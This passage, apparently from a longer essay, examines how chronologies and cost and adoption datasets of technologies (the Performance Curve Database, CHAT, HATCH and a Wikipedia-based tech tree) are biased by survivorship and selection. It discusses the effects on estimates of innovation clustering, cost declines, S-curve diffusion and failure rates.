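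Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen combined earlier lists into a new series and tested it in *Breaking the Waves* (2003). They started with the pattern chance alone would produce. If innovations arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Some years will still look crowded by chance. With an average of two innovations a year, about five years in every century will have five or more.

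Silverberg and Verspagen found that counts of basic innovations varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts (overdispersion). This was the weakest form of clustering they tested for, and the data supported none of the stronger forms. They concluded that economists who explained long waves by clusters of basic innovations had claimed more than the evidence supported. Even the overdispersion could come partly from how the lists were compiled. For example, an editor who knows the 1880s well may include six inventions from that decade and none from the next, which would make the listed innovations look more clustered than they were.

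Trying several lists is also a sensible check on base rates of jumps, but only if the lists come from separate sources. Two chronologies that rely on the same older book will agree even if that book was unrepresentative.

### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, measured the world's rate of innovation in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He counted the entries in *The History of Science and Technology*, a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the count by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then fell. Huebner inferred that technology might be approaching a limit.

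The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the list arbitrary and denied that it measured innovation at all. John Smart, who studies technological change, argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where people who compile chronologies are less likely to notice it. They would probably have noticed a new steam engine, for example, but may never list a better way of managing a computer's memory.

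Dividing by population makes the result even more sensitive to how editors choose entries. If a chronology had room for about the same number of entries for each year of the twentieth century, entries per head would fall by nearly three-quarters, because the world's population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6.1 billion in 2000. This would happen even if each person had become more inventive. The decline Huebner found could be real, but we can't tell from a count of entries whether it reflects less innovation or limited space in the book.

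### The historical tech tree

*The Universal Tech Tree*, a magazine essay by Étienne Fortier-Dubois in Asterisk, describes a much larger list. It is his attempt to place all the major inventions in history on one timeline and draw the connections between them. The tree runs from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections. Fortier-Dubois took the first several hundred technologies from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and added the rest by following references from one invention to another. He chose not to extract them automatically because he wanted to understand the history himself first.

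Unlike many compilers, he states his inclusion rules:

- A technology is knowledge that people created intentionally, for a practical purpose, and put into some physical form. This excludes works of art, games, political ideas and business models.
- A technology with its own Wikipedia page probably deserves an entry.
- It must make something new possible, rather than adjust an existing design.
- Its date is that of the first practical version or, for ancient technologies, the earliest date for which evidence survives.
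- If several people invented it independently, only the first invention gets an entry, unless the others had different consequences, as with writing.

Fortier-Dubois admits that some well-known technologies don't meet every part of the definition. For example, technologies are supposed to be created intentionally, but the process that hardens rubber was discovered by accident.

The rule about Wikipedia pages leaves the choice of granularity to Wikipedia's editors. It often produces narrower units than Sempere's survey, which has one entry for cycling, beginning in 1817. In the tree, the modern "safety" bicycle dates to 1885, and earlier machines, such as the penny-farthing, are separate designs. A jump that a survey finds within the history of cycling could fall between two entries in the tree.

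Requiring a new capability causes more trouble for base rates. For example, the tree leaves out later car models because they improved on the Benz car of 1885 without doing anything new. That makes sense for a map of inventions, but it removes much of the gradual progress needed for comparison with jumps. The share of entries that began with something new is close to 100 percent because the rule requires it. A researcher could still draw entries at random and look up how each improved after its invention.

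The starting date chosen for a technology affects any waiting time calculated from it. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) could date from 1927, when the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working one, from 1962, when two American companies reinvented them, or from 1968, when Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays. The blue LED, which made white LED lamps possible, arrived in 1993. If a researcher counted it as a discontinuity, the wait would be 66, 31 or 25 years from those three dates. Starting from the first practical version gives the shortest wait here, and it may also exclude inventions that never became practical.

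Fortier-Dubois calls the Wikipedia timeline "woefully incomplete". Months into the work, when he was sure he had all the most important technologies, he found he had missed the compass and semiconductors. If he could miss such important technologies while looking for them, obscure ones must be missing in far greater numbers. According to the tree's own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*, it is not meant to predict future technology, except in the weak sense that knowing history improves a person's picture of the world.

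The connections may be more useful to a survey than the entries, because they help identify cases that are not independent. For example, the tree links the revolver to the movie camera through a French astronomer's "photographic revolver" of 1874, which borrowed the gun's turning mechanism to take pictures in quick succession. With 1,700 connections among 1,550 technologies, a random sample of 50 would contain about two directly connected pairs on average. Someone compiling a survey could check whether a single advance had produced a jump in both technologies in each pair.

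## Reusing existing cost and adoption datasets

Encyclopedia entries rarely include a series of measurements, so researchers who want to test how technologies improve or spread usually reuse data that others have gathered, such as a consultancy's chemical prices or a ministry's telephone counts. They pool these series and report a result about "technologies". The pooled series then serve as a population, although the people who compiled them were not trying to represent one.

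### Ten unbroken years of records

Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute built the Performance Curve Database, an online collection of cost records for many products. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used 62 technologies from it to compare rules for forecasting costs. They included every technology for which they could find suitable data. A unit of the technology had to keep the same function throughout, as a kilogram of a chemical does, and the data had to cover both production and price or cost for at least ten years without a gap.

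Two of the rules they tested matter most here. The generalized form of Moore's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

Moore: cost = A × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units ever made, and the other letters are constants for each technology. Nagy and colleagues tested the rules on past data, much as Farmer and Lafond did later. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind.

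Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's law and Wright's law might be hard to tell apart. If cost falls exponentially at rate m, as in Moore's law, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then cost also follows Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. Suppose cost falls at a rate of 0.07 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.14. Then w is 0.5, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 29 percent. The two laws make different predictions only when production stops growing exponentially. If production stops altogether, for example, cost keeps falling under Moore's law but not under Wright's.

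Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases of this kind to separate the two laws, and that annual production in it rarely falls much. The inclusion rule probably contributed to the shortage, because products that sell badly seldom stay on the market for ten years with someone publishing their output.

### More series, same bias

Nagy and colleagues argue that including many independent datasets helps to make any biases in the database "random rather than systematic". They are discussing errors of measurement and estimation, and for those the argument is good. If one compiler overstates a price and another understates one, the errors tend to cancel. With 62 independent series, the random error in an average is about an eighth of that in a single series.

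But adding more series does not remove a bias that affects all of them in the same direction. Suppose companies launch 200 products. Half become 10 percent cheaper every year and sell for decades, and the other half never become cheaper and disappear within five years. The average product becomes 5 percent cheaper per year while it is on sale. A database that requires ten years of data will contain only products from the first half, so it will show an average of 10 percent however many products it includes.

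The ten-year rule excludes some failures, such as a machine that its manufacturer withdrew after four years, but not all of them. The Belfast flax comb sold for twenty-eight years before a rival replaced it, and it could have qualified if its makers had kept continuous accounts.

How much this matters depends on the question. Nagy and colleagues mainly wanted to rank forecasting rules, and they gave every rule the same data, so a shared bias might leave the ranking unchanged. The bias is more serious if the 62 are used as a sample of technologies to estimate how often costs fall. Nagy and colleagues also go somewhat beyond ranking by treating any given technology as a draw from a common group whose members differ only in a few parameters. Their data can support that assumption for technologies that last, but contain almost no evidence about those that don't.

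### Dropping the technologies that did not improve

Farmer and Lafond started from the same database, added a few other series and removed some near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. They then dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 include nuclear electricity, crude oil, gasoline, corn and refined cane sugar. The published rates for all 66 make it possible to calculate how much this changed the picture:

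| | 53 that remained | All 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly fall in cost | About 10% | About 8% |
| Median yearly fall in cost | About 7% | About 6% |
| Mean yearly fall, energy technologies only | About 6% | About 2% |
| Share with a statistically significant fall | 100% | 80% |

Across all technologies, the effect on the average is modest. Both means are higher than the medians because a few very fast technologies pull them up. The effect on energy is much larger, because 6 of the 10 energy technologies were among the 13. A forecaster using the shorter list would get a typical rate for energy almost three times as high, and would find no technologies that failed to become clearly cheaper, although one in five on the full list did.

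The significance test also removed some technologies that did become cheaper. It compares the average yearly change in cost with the amount of noise in the series:

t = average yearly change ÷ (standard deviation of the yearly changes ÷ √number of changes)

Brazilian ethanol was dropped even though its cost fell by about 5 percent a year, faster than 14 of the technologies that remained, because the cost fluctuated so much that t was only about 1.1. American milk was kept because its cost, which fell by only about 2 percent a year, did so steadily and over so many years that t was about 9. The test therefore favors smooth progress as well as fast progress.

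The list contains two cost series for magnesium. One covers 40 years and passes the test, with costs falling by about 4 percent a year. The other covers 19 years and shows almost no change, so it is among the 13 that fail. Whether magnesium counts as an improving technology therefore depends on which series a compiler happened to find.

Farmer and Lafond give two defenses. They say they are interested in technologies that are improving, which is a legitimate choice of population. They also report that their results hold up when they remove data. In 10,000 trials, they randomly discarded about half of the 53 technologies, and forecast errors grew with the length of the forecast in much the same way each time.

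Those trials are good evidence that a few unusual technologies did not produce the result. They can't show whether excluding the 13 mattered, because every random half came from the 53. A more direct check would be to put the 13 back and repeat the forecasts.

The forecasts may still hold if technologies that did not improve are included. The method extrapolates each technology's own recent trend, so it can forecast flat costs as easily as falling ones. Nagy and colleagues, who did not require technologies to have improved, name refined cane sugar among the series with the best forecasts, along with beer, sodium and aluminum.

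Farmer and Lafond applied the test to each technology's full record, but their forecasts use only the earlier part. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear electricity in its early years could not have known that it would be excluded. The accuracy they measured therefore applies to technologies that turned out to improve, and a forecaster today has to decide whether a technology will be one of them before its record is complete.

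### Chemicals up to 1972

Chemicals make up 43 of the 66 technologies, or 65 percent, and 39 of the 53. According to Farmer and Lafond, the chemical series end abruptly because the data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The firm was then promoting the experience curve, the idea that costs fall predictably as a company or industry produces more. It therefore had a reason to look for products that fit the curve, although that doesn't prove it left out products that didn't.

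Chemicals suit the rules of the database well, since a ton of benzene in 1970 is much the same product as a ton in 1955. But series that share a source, an industry and a period are not independent. Their costs may have fallen together because of cheap oil or fast postwar growth, and if so, dozens of them provide much less evidence than the same number of independent series would. The book came out just before the oil price rises of 1973 and 1974, which raised the cost of many chemicals. In survey terms, these series are censored, because the record ended before their outcome was known.

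Later work has repeatedly used this kind of data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* tested forecasts on 51 products and technologies with data on both cost and experience. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, brings together a decade of such models from the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. These studies can show that a method keeps working as its developers refine it, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work on technologies that never entered the databases.

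### What adoption datasets let in

Adoption datasets record how much people use a technology, so they can include technologies that haven't become cheaper. Two large ones that cover many countries are the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT) and the newer Historical Adoption of Technologies dataset (HATCH). Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito described an early form of CHAT in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. It covered about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. Greene, Gidden and colleagues analyzed an expanded version of HATCH in 2026.

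Each dataset's purpose affects which technologies are useful to include. CHAT lets economists compare countries, so it needs technologies that many countries adopted and counted. A machine that only one country tried would contribute little. Greene and colleagues use HATCH to judge how quickly the world could adopt technologies that reduce greenhouse gas emissions, so they need technologies with a measurable history of growth, and one that never spread is of little use.

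CHAT and HATCH both use a loose definition of technology, and in practice the hardest requirement to meet is that someone recorded the numbers. The series that later researchers drew from CHAT include heart transplants, primary school enrollment and the tonnage of sailing ships. Those from HATCH include vaccines, dishwashers, beer, zinc and nuclear weapons. The series collected from these sources even include Britain's gross domestic product.

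HATCH also has more recent series than CHAT. Among the 120 series from several datasets listed in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), none from CHAT goes beyond 2003, while many from HATCH continue to 2021. A technology that took off after 2003 could therefore enter a sample through HATCH but not through those CHAT series. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) addresses this gap by extending existing databases to recent digital and renewable energy technologies, giving a set of 31 technologies in 139 countries. Such extensions make a dataset more current but do not add the new technologies that failed in the same years.

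An increase in record-keeping can also look like adoption. When CHAT or HATCH has figures only for separate countries, Wagenvoort adds them up to approximate a world total and treats a missing entry as zero. If ten countries used a machine in 1950 but only two counted it, the total for that year will be too low. As the other eight begin to publish figures, the machine will seem to spread even if its use hasn't grown.

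### From 1,362 series to 120 technologies

In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) pooled series from CHAT, HATCH and other sources to study S-curves, in which growth is slow at first, then fast, and then levels off at a ceiling. They report that 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, followed S-curves of nearly the same shape, and that forecasts based on this shape were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead.

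All 120 are mature. The thesis, which contains a version of the paper, shows how the cleaning process selected them:

| Condition | Series left | Different technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from all sources | 1,362 | 339 |
| At least ten data points | 958 | 290 |
| Has passed 80% of its estimated ceiling | 668 | 216 |
| At least five data points below 35% of the ceiling | 457 | 155 |
| One series for each technology | 155 | 155 |
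| No poor data or doubtful ceiling | 121 | 121 |
| No near-copy of another series | 120 | 120 |

The 80 percent rule removed 74 technologies. The rule makes sense for checking forecasts, since researchers need to know the outcome. But among new technologies, it favors those that spread quickly. The series for rotavirus vaccine begins in 2006 and qualified because the vaccine had passed 80 percent of its estimated ceiling by 2021. A technology that appeared in the same year but spread too slowly to reach that level by 2021 would be excluded.

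"Mature" does not mean that a technology met anyone's hopes. Wagenvoort estimates each ceiling from the data, so the ceiling is the level at which growth seems to stop, not the size of the market that people once expected. Nuclear electricity is one of the 120, although its share of the world's useful energy leveled off at about 4.5 percent. As a result, the cost study and the adoption study treat some energy technologies in opposite ways:

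| Technology | Farmer and Lafond's 53, chosen by cost | Wagenvoort and colleagues' 120, chosen by adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Included, because costs fell | Left out, because use is still growing fast |
| Wind power | Included, because costs fell | Left out, because growth has not leveled off |
| Nuclear electricity | Left out, because costs did not fall | Included, because growth leveled off |
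| Crude oil | Left out, because costs did not clearly fall | Included, because growth leveled off |

Wagenvoort also removed series with sudden jumps, such as those for hospital beds and cheques, reasoning that S-curves assume smooth growth and that the jumps suggested poor data. That may well be right in each case, but an estimate of how often technologies jump based on the remaining 120 would leave out the abrupt changes he removed.

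Wagenvoort also removed the period in which a technology's use declined, so only the original records show how technologies fade. An automatic test found such a decline in 306 of the 1,362 series, and a visual check then changed the cutoff in 85 of them. The cleaned series for the insecticide DDT ends in 1965 and the one for telegraphs in 1942, so both show only growth.

The 120 are not fully separate cases either. Three entries concern hybrid corn, three concern ammonia production, including its total, and five are kinds of transplant. The last step in the table removed only one series, a polio vaccine whose fluctuations closely matched those of another vaccine in India.

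The selection also matters for the finding that S-curves are nearly universal, because S-curves will fit well if a compiler keeps only series that rise and level off. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito had concluded that technologies do not follow the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve, when measured by how intensively people use them. Wagenvoort and colleagues prefer a slightly different curve, which accounts for part of the disagreement. But even the logistic curve explains more than 90 percent of the variation for a typical technology among the 120 in the thesis.

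The thesis describes S-curve growth as an assumption of the model and treats the accuracy of the forecasts as dependent on it.

### What the forecasts are conditional on

Wagenvoort and colleagues list AI among the technologies whose growth is vital to forecast, and offer a validated method for "any technology that follows an S-curve". The S-curve condition is important, because their tests measure accuracy only for technologies that had at least ten data points, had records from early in their growth, later levelled off, and had passed 80 percent of their ceiling by the time researchers looked back. A young technology meets at most the first two of these conditions.

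Suppose the method gives a new technology a 90 percent chance of reaching some level of use by 2040, but there is a 60 percent chance that the technology will complete an S-curve at all. If it has no chance of reaching that level otherwise, its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. The method doesn't supply the 60 percent, which has to come from a population that includes technologies that never completed an S-curve.

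The stage from which a forecast starts is also known only in hindsight, since someone watching a young technology can't tell whether it has reached 5 percent of its ceiling or 60 percent. The hardest tests start at 5 percent, and 68 of the 120 technologies had enough early data for this. All 68 went on to grow at least sixteenfold, because the inclusion rule required them to pass 80 percent of their ceilings. For technologies that are still growing, Wagenvoort's own estimates put solar power anywhere from 0.3 to 14 percent of the way to its ceiling, and wind power anywhere from 12 to 63 percent.

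### Tests on stalled and failed technologies

The thesis does test the method on some cases that Wagenvoort chose because they were likely to go wrong. The most relevant is nuclear energy. A forecast based on data up to 1974 puts the most likely output in 2024 at about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The actual figure was still within the forecast's wide range, near the bottom. A second forecast, based on data up to 1984, did reasonably well because growth had already slowed after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

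The nuclear case shows that the method, at least when its range is wide enough, can allow for a technology that stalls, but it doesn't show how often technologies stall. Wagenvoort attributes the rarity of such disruptions in the data partly to selection bias. Nuclear power is also far from a complete failure, since reactors still run and companies are building more.

Wagenvoort also repeated the analysis on a larger set of 154 technologies and got similar results. The 34 additions were series that the later steps had removed, mostly for poor data or a doubtful ceiling. All of them had already passed the 80 percent rule, so adding them tests whether the manual cleaning affected the results, not whether the method works on failures. Carbon capture and storage is missing from the original 120 because it had fewer than 15 data points worldwide and no sign of leveling off. Neither set can include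 a technology that people abandoned before it had ten data points, so neither can be used to estimate how often that happens.

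## Why successful technologies are better documented

The ten-year data rule excludes a technology that people abandoned after three years, but such a technology has usually begun to disappear from the record long before researchers apply the rule. A cost series or an encyclopedia article exists because several people, often decades apart, each thought the technology was worth the effort of documenting. Most of them are more likely to make that effort if the technology succeeded.

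### From a sale to a reference book

A record often begins when someone sells or patents a technology. Household techniques tend to go unrecorded, because a family that finds a better way to dry fish and teaches it to the neighbors creates neither an invoice nor a patent. Inventors who prefer secrecy leave no patent either, and *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), which uses an index of patents from 1617 to 1852, acknowledges that it has to omit valuable secret inventions. Other inventions are missing because the law did not allow patents on them. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) says that nobody has remedied this weakness of patent statistics, but that most economic historians accept it.

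Next, a statistical office or trade association counts the technology. It has little reason to create a category for a product that few people buy, so a machine that its maker withdrew after three years may appear only under "other machinery", if at all.

Someone also has to write about the technology, and military projects can drop out at this step because the people who know about them may not publish. Britain's Colossus machines helped to break German ciphers from 1944, but the government kept them secret until the 1970s, so histories of the computer written before then left them out. Veterans and governments may eventually want credit for a secret success, but fewer people have a reason to reveal a secret failure.

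Later writers cite the accounts they can find and read. A non-Western invention may be well documented at home and still go uncited because few of these writers know the language. Finally, editors of reference works choose their entries from what others have published, so they also miss any technology left out at an earlier stage.

These losses compound. Suppose 100 technologies succeed and 100 fail, and at each of the five steps a success has a 90 percent chance of staying in the record and a failure has a 70 percent chance. About 59 successes and 17 failures will reach the reference book, so about 78 percent of its entries will be successes. The book ends up this skewed even though no single step looks very unfair, and its editors need not have favored successes more than the clerks did.

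### The pioneers that surveys missed

Marketing researchers have measured part of this gap. They once had strong evidence that market pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, keep a large share of the market for decades. Most of that evidence came from two databases, PIMS and ASSESSOR, which covered only businesses and brands that had survived. The PIMS researchers also let each business classify itself, and 52 percent said they were among the pioneers in their markets.

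Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 50 product categories using 450 magazine articles and 125 books, and looked for accounts written close to the events. Magazines of the 1960s, for example, praised Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising, as the most fabulous success among restaurant chains. A modern reader would guess that this description referred to McDonald's.

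Golder and Tellis identified the pioneer in 36 of the categories. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it no longer sold the product under its original brand name, and 17 of the 36 had failed.

| | Databases of survivors | Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers that failed | Not counted | 47% |
| Average market share of pioneers | About 30% | 10% |
| Pioneers that now lead their market | Almost half | 11% |

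The missing failures account for a little under half of the difference in market share. A failed pioneer has a share of zero, and leaving the failures out raises Golder and Tellis's average from 10 to 19 percent. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the databases counted successful latecomers as pioneers. The companies that led each market when its sales began to grow quickly had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Their average share was 28 percent, almost exactly what the databases showed for "pioneers". One earlier study, for example, treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

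Famous pioneers also failed less often in Golder and Tellis's samples. In the seven categories they chose because the pioneers were famous, two pioneers had failed (29 percent), compared with 9 of 17 (53 percent) in their main sample of recent consumer products. Seven cases are too few to establish the size of the difference, but its direction is consistent with survivorship bias.

In the other 14 categories, such as soap and flour, the trade was too old for anyone to identify its pioneer. The failure rate for all 50 categories would be 34 percent if none of these 14 pioneers failed and 62 percent if all of them did, as Golder and Tellis think likely.

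None of these figures is a failure rate for technologies. Golder and Tellis chose only well-established categories, such as dishwashers, fax machines and light beer, which all caught on even where the first company to sell them did not succeed. Their study, too, therefore leaves out products that nobody wanted from any company.

### Short lists, short series and late starting dates

Success affects the record in three ways that are easy to confuse, and each distorts a different estimate.

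People who compile lists of technologies are more likely to include successful ones than failed ones. This survivorship bias lowers the failure rate in their lists, but does not necessarily change the share of technologies that jumped.

Successful technologies also have longer data series, which give researchers more years to find a jump in. Suppose every technology has a 0.5 percent chance of a jump each year. A researcher with 100 years of data on a success has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one, while a researcher with 10 years of data on a failure has a 5 percent chance. The success will look far more prone to jumps, even though it isn't. Dividing the number of jumps by the years of data corrects for this, but it doesn't correct for the omission of failures that never reached the list.

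Finally, people forget the failed attempts that came before a success, so its history seems to begin later than it did. A researcher who dated Golder and Tellis's categories from their early market leaders would date them 13 years too late on average, and would conclude that new products catch on much faster than they do. The first remembered version may also be fairly good already, which can make progress look abrupt. Magaudda and Balbi, in *Theorizing failure in digital media. Four eclectic theses*, find that histories of digital media usually start when a device goes on sale, as if it spread at once. When these histories do include failures, they mostly treat them as preparation for a later success.

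A compiler who tracks down forgotten failures can therefore repair the list and still have only two or three years of data on each.

### Why risky choices look good among survivors

Missing failures can also make a risky practice look better than it is. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed how this happens when managers learn from the companies around them. Those companies are survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful. A risky practice that has no effect on average performance can then seem to improve it.

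For example, suppose 100 cautious companies each earn a return of 5 percent. Another 100 take a gamble, and half earn 25 percent while half lose 15 percent, so they also average 5 percent. If the companies that lost money close, an observer will see cautious companies earning 5 percent and risky ones earning 25 percent, and will wrongly conclude that taking risks raises average returns, despite having measured every visible company correctly. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell once asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures, and they replied that they were interested in success.

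A history that covers only successful technologies can also make attempts at a technological leap look more likely to succeed than they are. Suppose 100 teams try to improve a pump gradually and 80 of them produce one that sells, while another 100 try a radically new design and 10 succeed. A historian of the pumps that sold will find 80 gradual improvements and 10 radical designs, and can correctly conclude that one in nine successful pumps was radical. But the history will leave out the 90 radical designs that failed. A forecaster who wants to know whether a current attempt at a leap will succeed needs the success rate of such attempts, here one in ten, which can't be calculated from a list of successes alone.

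Researchers face the same temptation as managers. Most studies of organizations use historical data, and Denrell and Kovács (2008) note in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies* that these studies typically concentrate on practices that spread widely, because those have more data.

### Histories of invention and histories of use

Historians can also leave out a widely used technology because it was old. David Edgerton argues in *Creole technologies and global histories* that most histories of technology follow a few inventions that later became important, and mainly cover the years when these were new.

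Edgerton's main example is the horse. Horse transport in Britain peaked in the early twentieth century, long after the railways arrived, because trains carried goods between towns and horses carried them to and from the stations. In 1924 the largest British railway company had about 10,000 horses, about 10,000 locomotives and just over 1,000 motor vehicles. At the beginning of 1945 the German army had 1.2 million horses. Histories of the same decades concentrate on cars, aircraft and nuclear power.

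Horses dropped out at a different step from failed products. Railways and armies counted their horses carefully, so Edgerton can give the numbers, but historians who date a technology by its invention left horses out of their accounts of the twentieth century. A compiler can repair this kind of omission by going back to the counts, which isn't possible for the fish-drying technique because no counts exist.

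According to Edgerton, histories that emphasize invention neglect poor countries most, because these countries have produced few of the inventions that historians follow. Accounts of technology in India concentrate on railways, steel plants and hydroelectric dams that came from elsewhere, and seldom mention handlooms or donkey carts. Historians also tend to assume that old techniques only decline. A survey of Cuba that ended in 1990 would have shown working oxen in decline, because their number fell from 500,000 in 1960 to 163,000 in 1990 as Soviet tractors arrived. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, the number rose to 380,000 by the late 1990s, and the oxen replaced 40,000 tractors.

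In *From innovation to use* (1999), Edgerton adds that historians have to separate innovation from use if they want to study gender, race and class. This matters especially for household techniques, since many of their users never invented or sold anything. Reviewing Edgerton's work in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, Shapin observes that the technologies people notice most are often the ones that matter least in their lives.

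Sociologists who study how innovations spread have a related problem, which Everett Rogers described in later editions of *Diffusion of Innovations* as a pro-innovation bias. This is the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without altering it. Rogers traced the bias partly to funding, because agencies that promote an innovation often pay for the research on it. He also blamed a lack of evidence about failures. Researchers can interview adopters years after an innovation spreads, but one that fails to spread leaves few traces to investigate. Researchers therefore learned more about adoption than about rejection, and more about fast diffusion than slow.

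### Who decides what failed

Even with complete records, a compiler has to decide which technologies failed. Gooday (1998), in *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, argues that people judge a technology by the standards of their society, and that the outcome depends on what its users expected, what skills they had and what they could afford. Gooday rejects the assumption that failure is a property of the technology itself, which underlies two ways historians have used the word. Some treat failures as defective technologies, clearly different from successes, while others treat failure as a normal step toward later success.

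The *Great Eastern*, a liner of record size, was unprofitable but later laid telegraph cables. A shareholder, an engineer and a telegraph company could have agreed on all these facts and still disagreed about whether the ship was a failure, so a count of failures depends on whose criteria it uses. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Coopersmith also counts technologies as failures if they worked but arrived late, performed below their potential or made poor economic sense, a definition that covers many technologies usually considered successes.

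Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the decisions were essentially the same.

Gooday's argument still allows for a failure rate, but only relative to a stated standard of failure. Golder and Tellis count a pioneer as having failed when sales under the original brand name end. This standard is crude. They point out that a pioneer may have made a good profit before leaving the market, and that some brands stay on sale long after they should have been withdrawn. But two people who apply the standard to the same records will usually agree, whereas they might disagree about whether the product was a disappointment.

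### How uneven Wikipedia is

Researchers have measured gaps in Wikipedia and Wikidata, its database of structured facts, though mostly in their coverage of people rather than technologies. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of gaps in Wikidata and found that the largest group concerned gender.

Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined 6.5 million entries for people from August 2026. Only 38 percent of the entries gave any citizenship. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53 percent of the citizenship statements but have 14 percent of the world's population. These regions had a larger share of the world's people a century ago, so the comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance for historical figures. Among birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.5 percent were rural,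 compared with a global baseline of 27 percent. If the same is true of technologies, village techniques will be scarcer in Wikidata than city ones.

Every person in Kronk's data has a name label in English, but only 18 percent have one in Hindi and 5 percent in Swahili, so a search in those languages will miss most of the entries. Searching only in English also leaves gaps. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias* (2025) gives figures showing that English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million of the 60 million articles in all languages in 2022. Many of the others cover the same subjects, so someone who reads only English misses less than 89 percent of the subjects. But *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the English edition lacks many topics found in other languages, and leaves out facts even on topics they share.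 Readers widely assume that it contains everything the others do.

Coverage also leans toward recent centuries. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017) extracted dates from articles on national history in 30 languages and found that 60 to 80 percent fell after 1800 and very few before 1500. This is partly because many nation states are young. For technologies, some of the lean would be justified, because there have been far more of them since 1800.

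*Cosmos 1.0* (Gong, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) shows how these gaps can enter a list of technologies. Gong and colleagues started from the English Wikipedia article "List of emerging technologies" and used a language model of Wikipedia to find related articles. After removing most of the people, organizations and other entries that were not technologies, they had 29,030 articles. They then kept only those with more than 2,500 page views in each of three years. This rule was meant to remove noise, but it cut the list by 19 percent, to 23,544, based on popularity. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent well-known technologies and often overlook non-Western ones.

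It is unclear whether these gaps distort the rate of jumps in a survey such as Sempere's Wikipedia sample. A compiler would have to find some of the missing Indian or medieval technologies to tell whether they jumped more often than modern European ones.

### Failures that people remember

Some failures are among the best-documented events in the history of technology. *Explaining technology failure* lists the chemical leak at Bhopal, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. All of these involved technologies already in use. A reactor design that no power company ordered can't have an accident that leads to inquiries, documentaries and encyclopedia articles.

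Someone who lists failures from memory will therefore remember dangerous technologies and overlook unwanted ones. This can reverse the effect Denrell described. If disasters stay in the record while ordinary results drop out, risky technologies will look worse than they are.

People seem to underestimate how common failures are when those failures get little attention. *The Failure Gap* (2026), a blog post about a 2025 paper of the same name, reports that failure occurred about 61 percent of the time across more than 30 areas of life, while people's guesses averaged 41 percent. The examples include restaurants that close and painkillers that bring no relief, so the figures can't be used as a failure rate for technologies.

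Research on fads has a similar gap. Researchers deliberately study failures, but only of practices that first became popular. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, looked for a source that would also include those that never did. They took all 662,868 words that appeared in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2006 but not in the previous five years. About 63 percent were mentioned only once, and only 3 percent were mentioned ten or more times in a year. Many of the rest were misspellings rather than failed innovations, so the share of promising ideas that never caught on may be lower than these figures suggest.

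When Denrell and Kovács analyzed only words that had once been popular, the omission also made a recent rise in mentions appear to cause further rises more strongly than in the full set. A forecaster who learned about failure from cases like "Napster", a word that rose and then fell, would know how popular things decline but would be too confident that a new thing with growing publicity will become popular.

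## Lists drawn up before the outcome is known

Denrell and Kovács could count the words that never caught on because they collected every new word in the *New York Times*, whatever happened to it later. Someone compiling a list of technologies can do the same by listing every candidate at an early date, closing the list, and then finding out what became of each entry. Technologies that disappear after that date then stay in the denominator of the base rate.

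A list drawn up before the outcome is known still omits technologies that had already failed, so technologies should be added when they first appear. Suppose companies launch ten new machines every year, of which five leave the market within a year and five stay for twenty. A list of every machine on sale on a given day will contain about 5 short-lived machines and 100 long-lived ones, so about 95 percent of it will be long-lived. A list of only that year's new machines will contain five of each.

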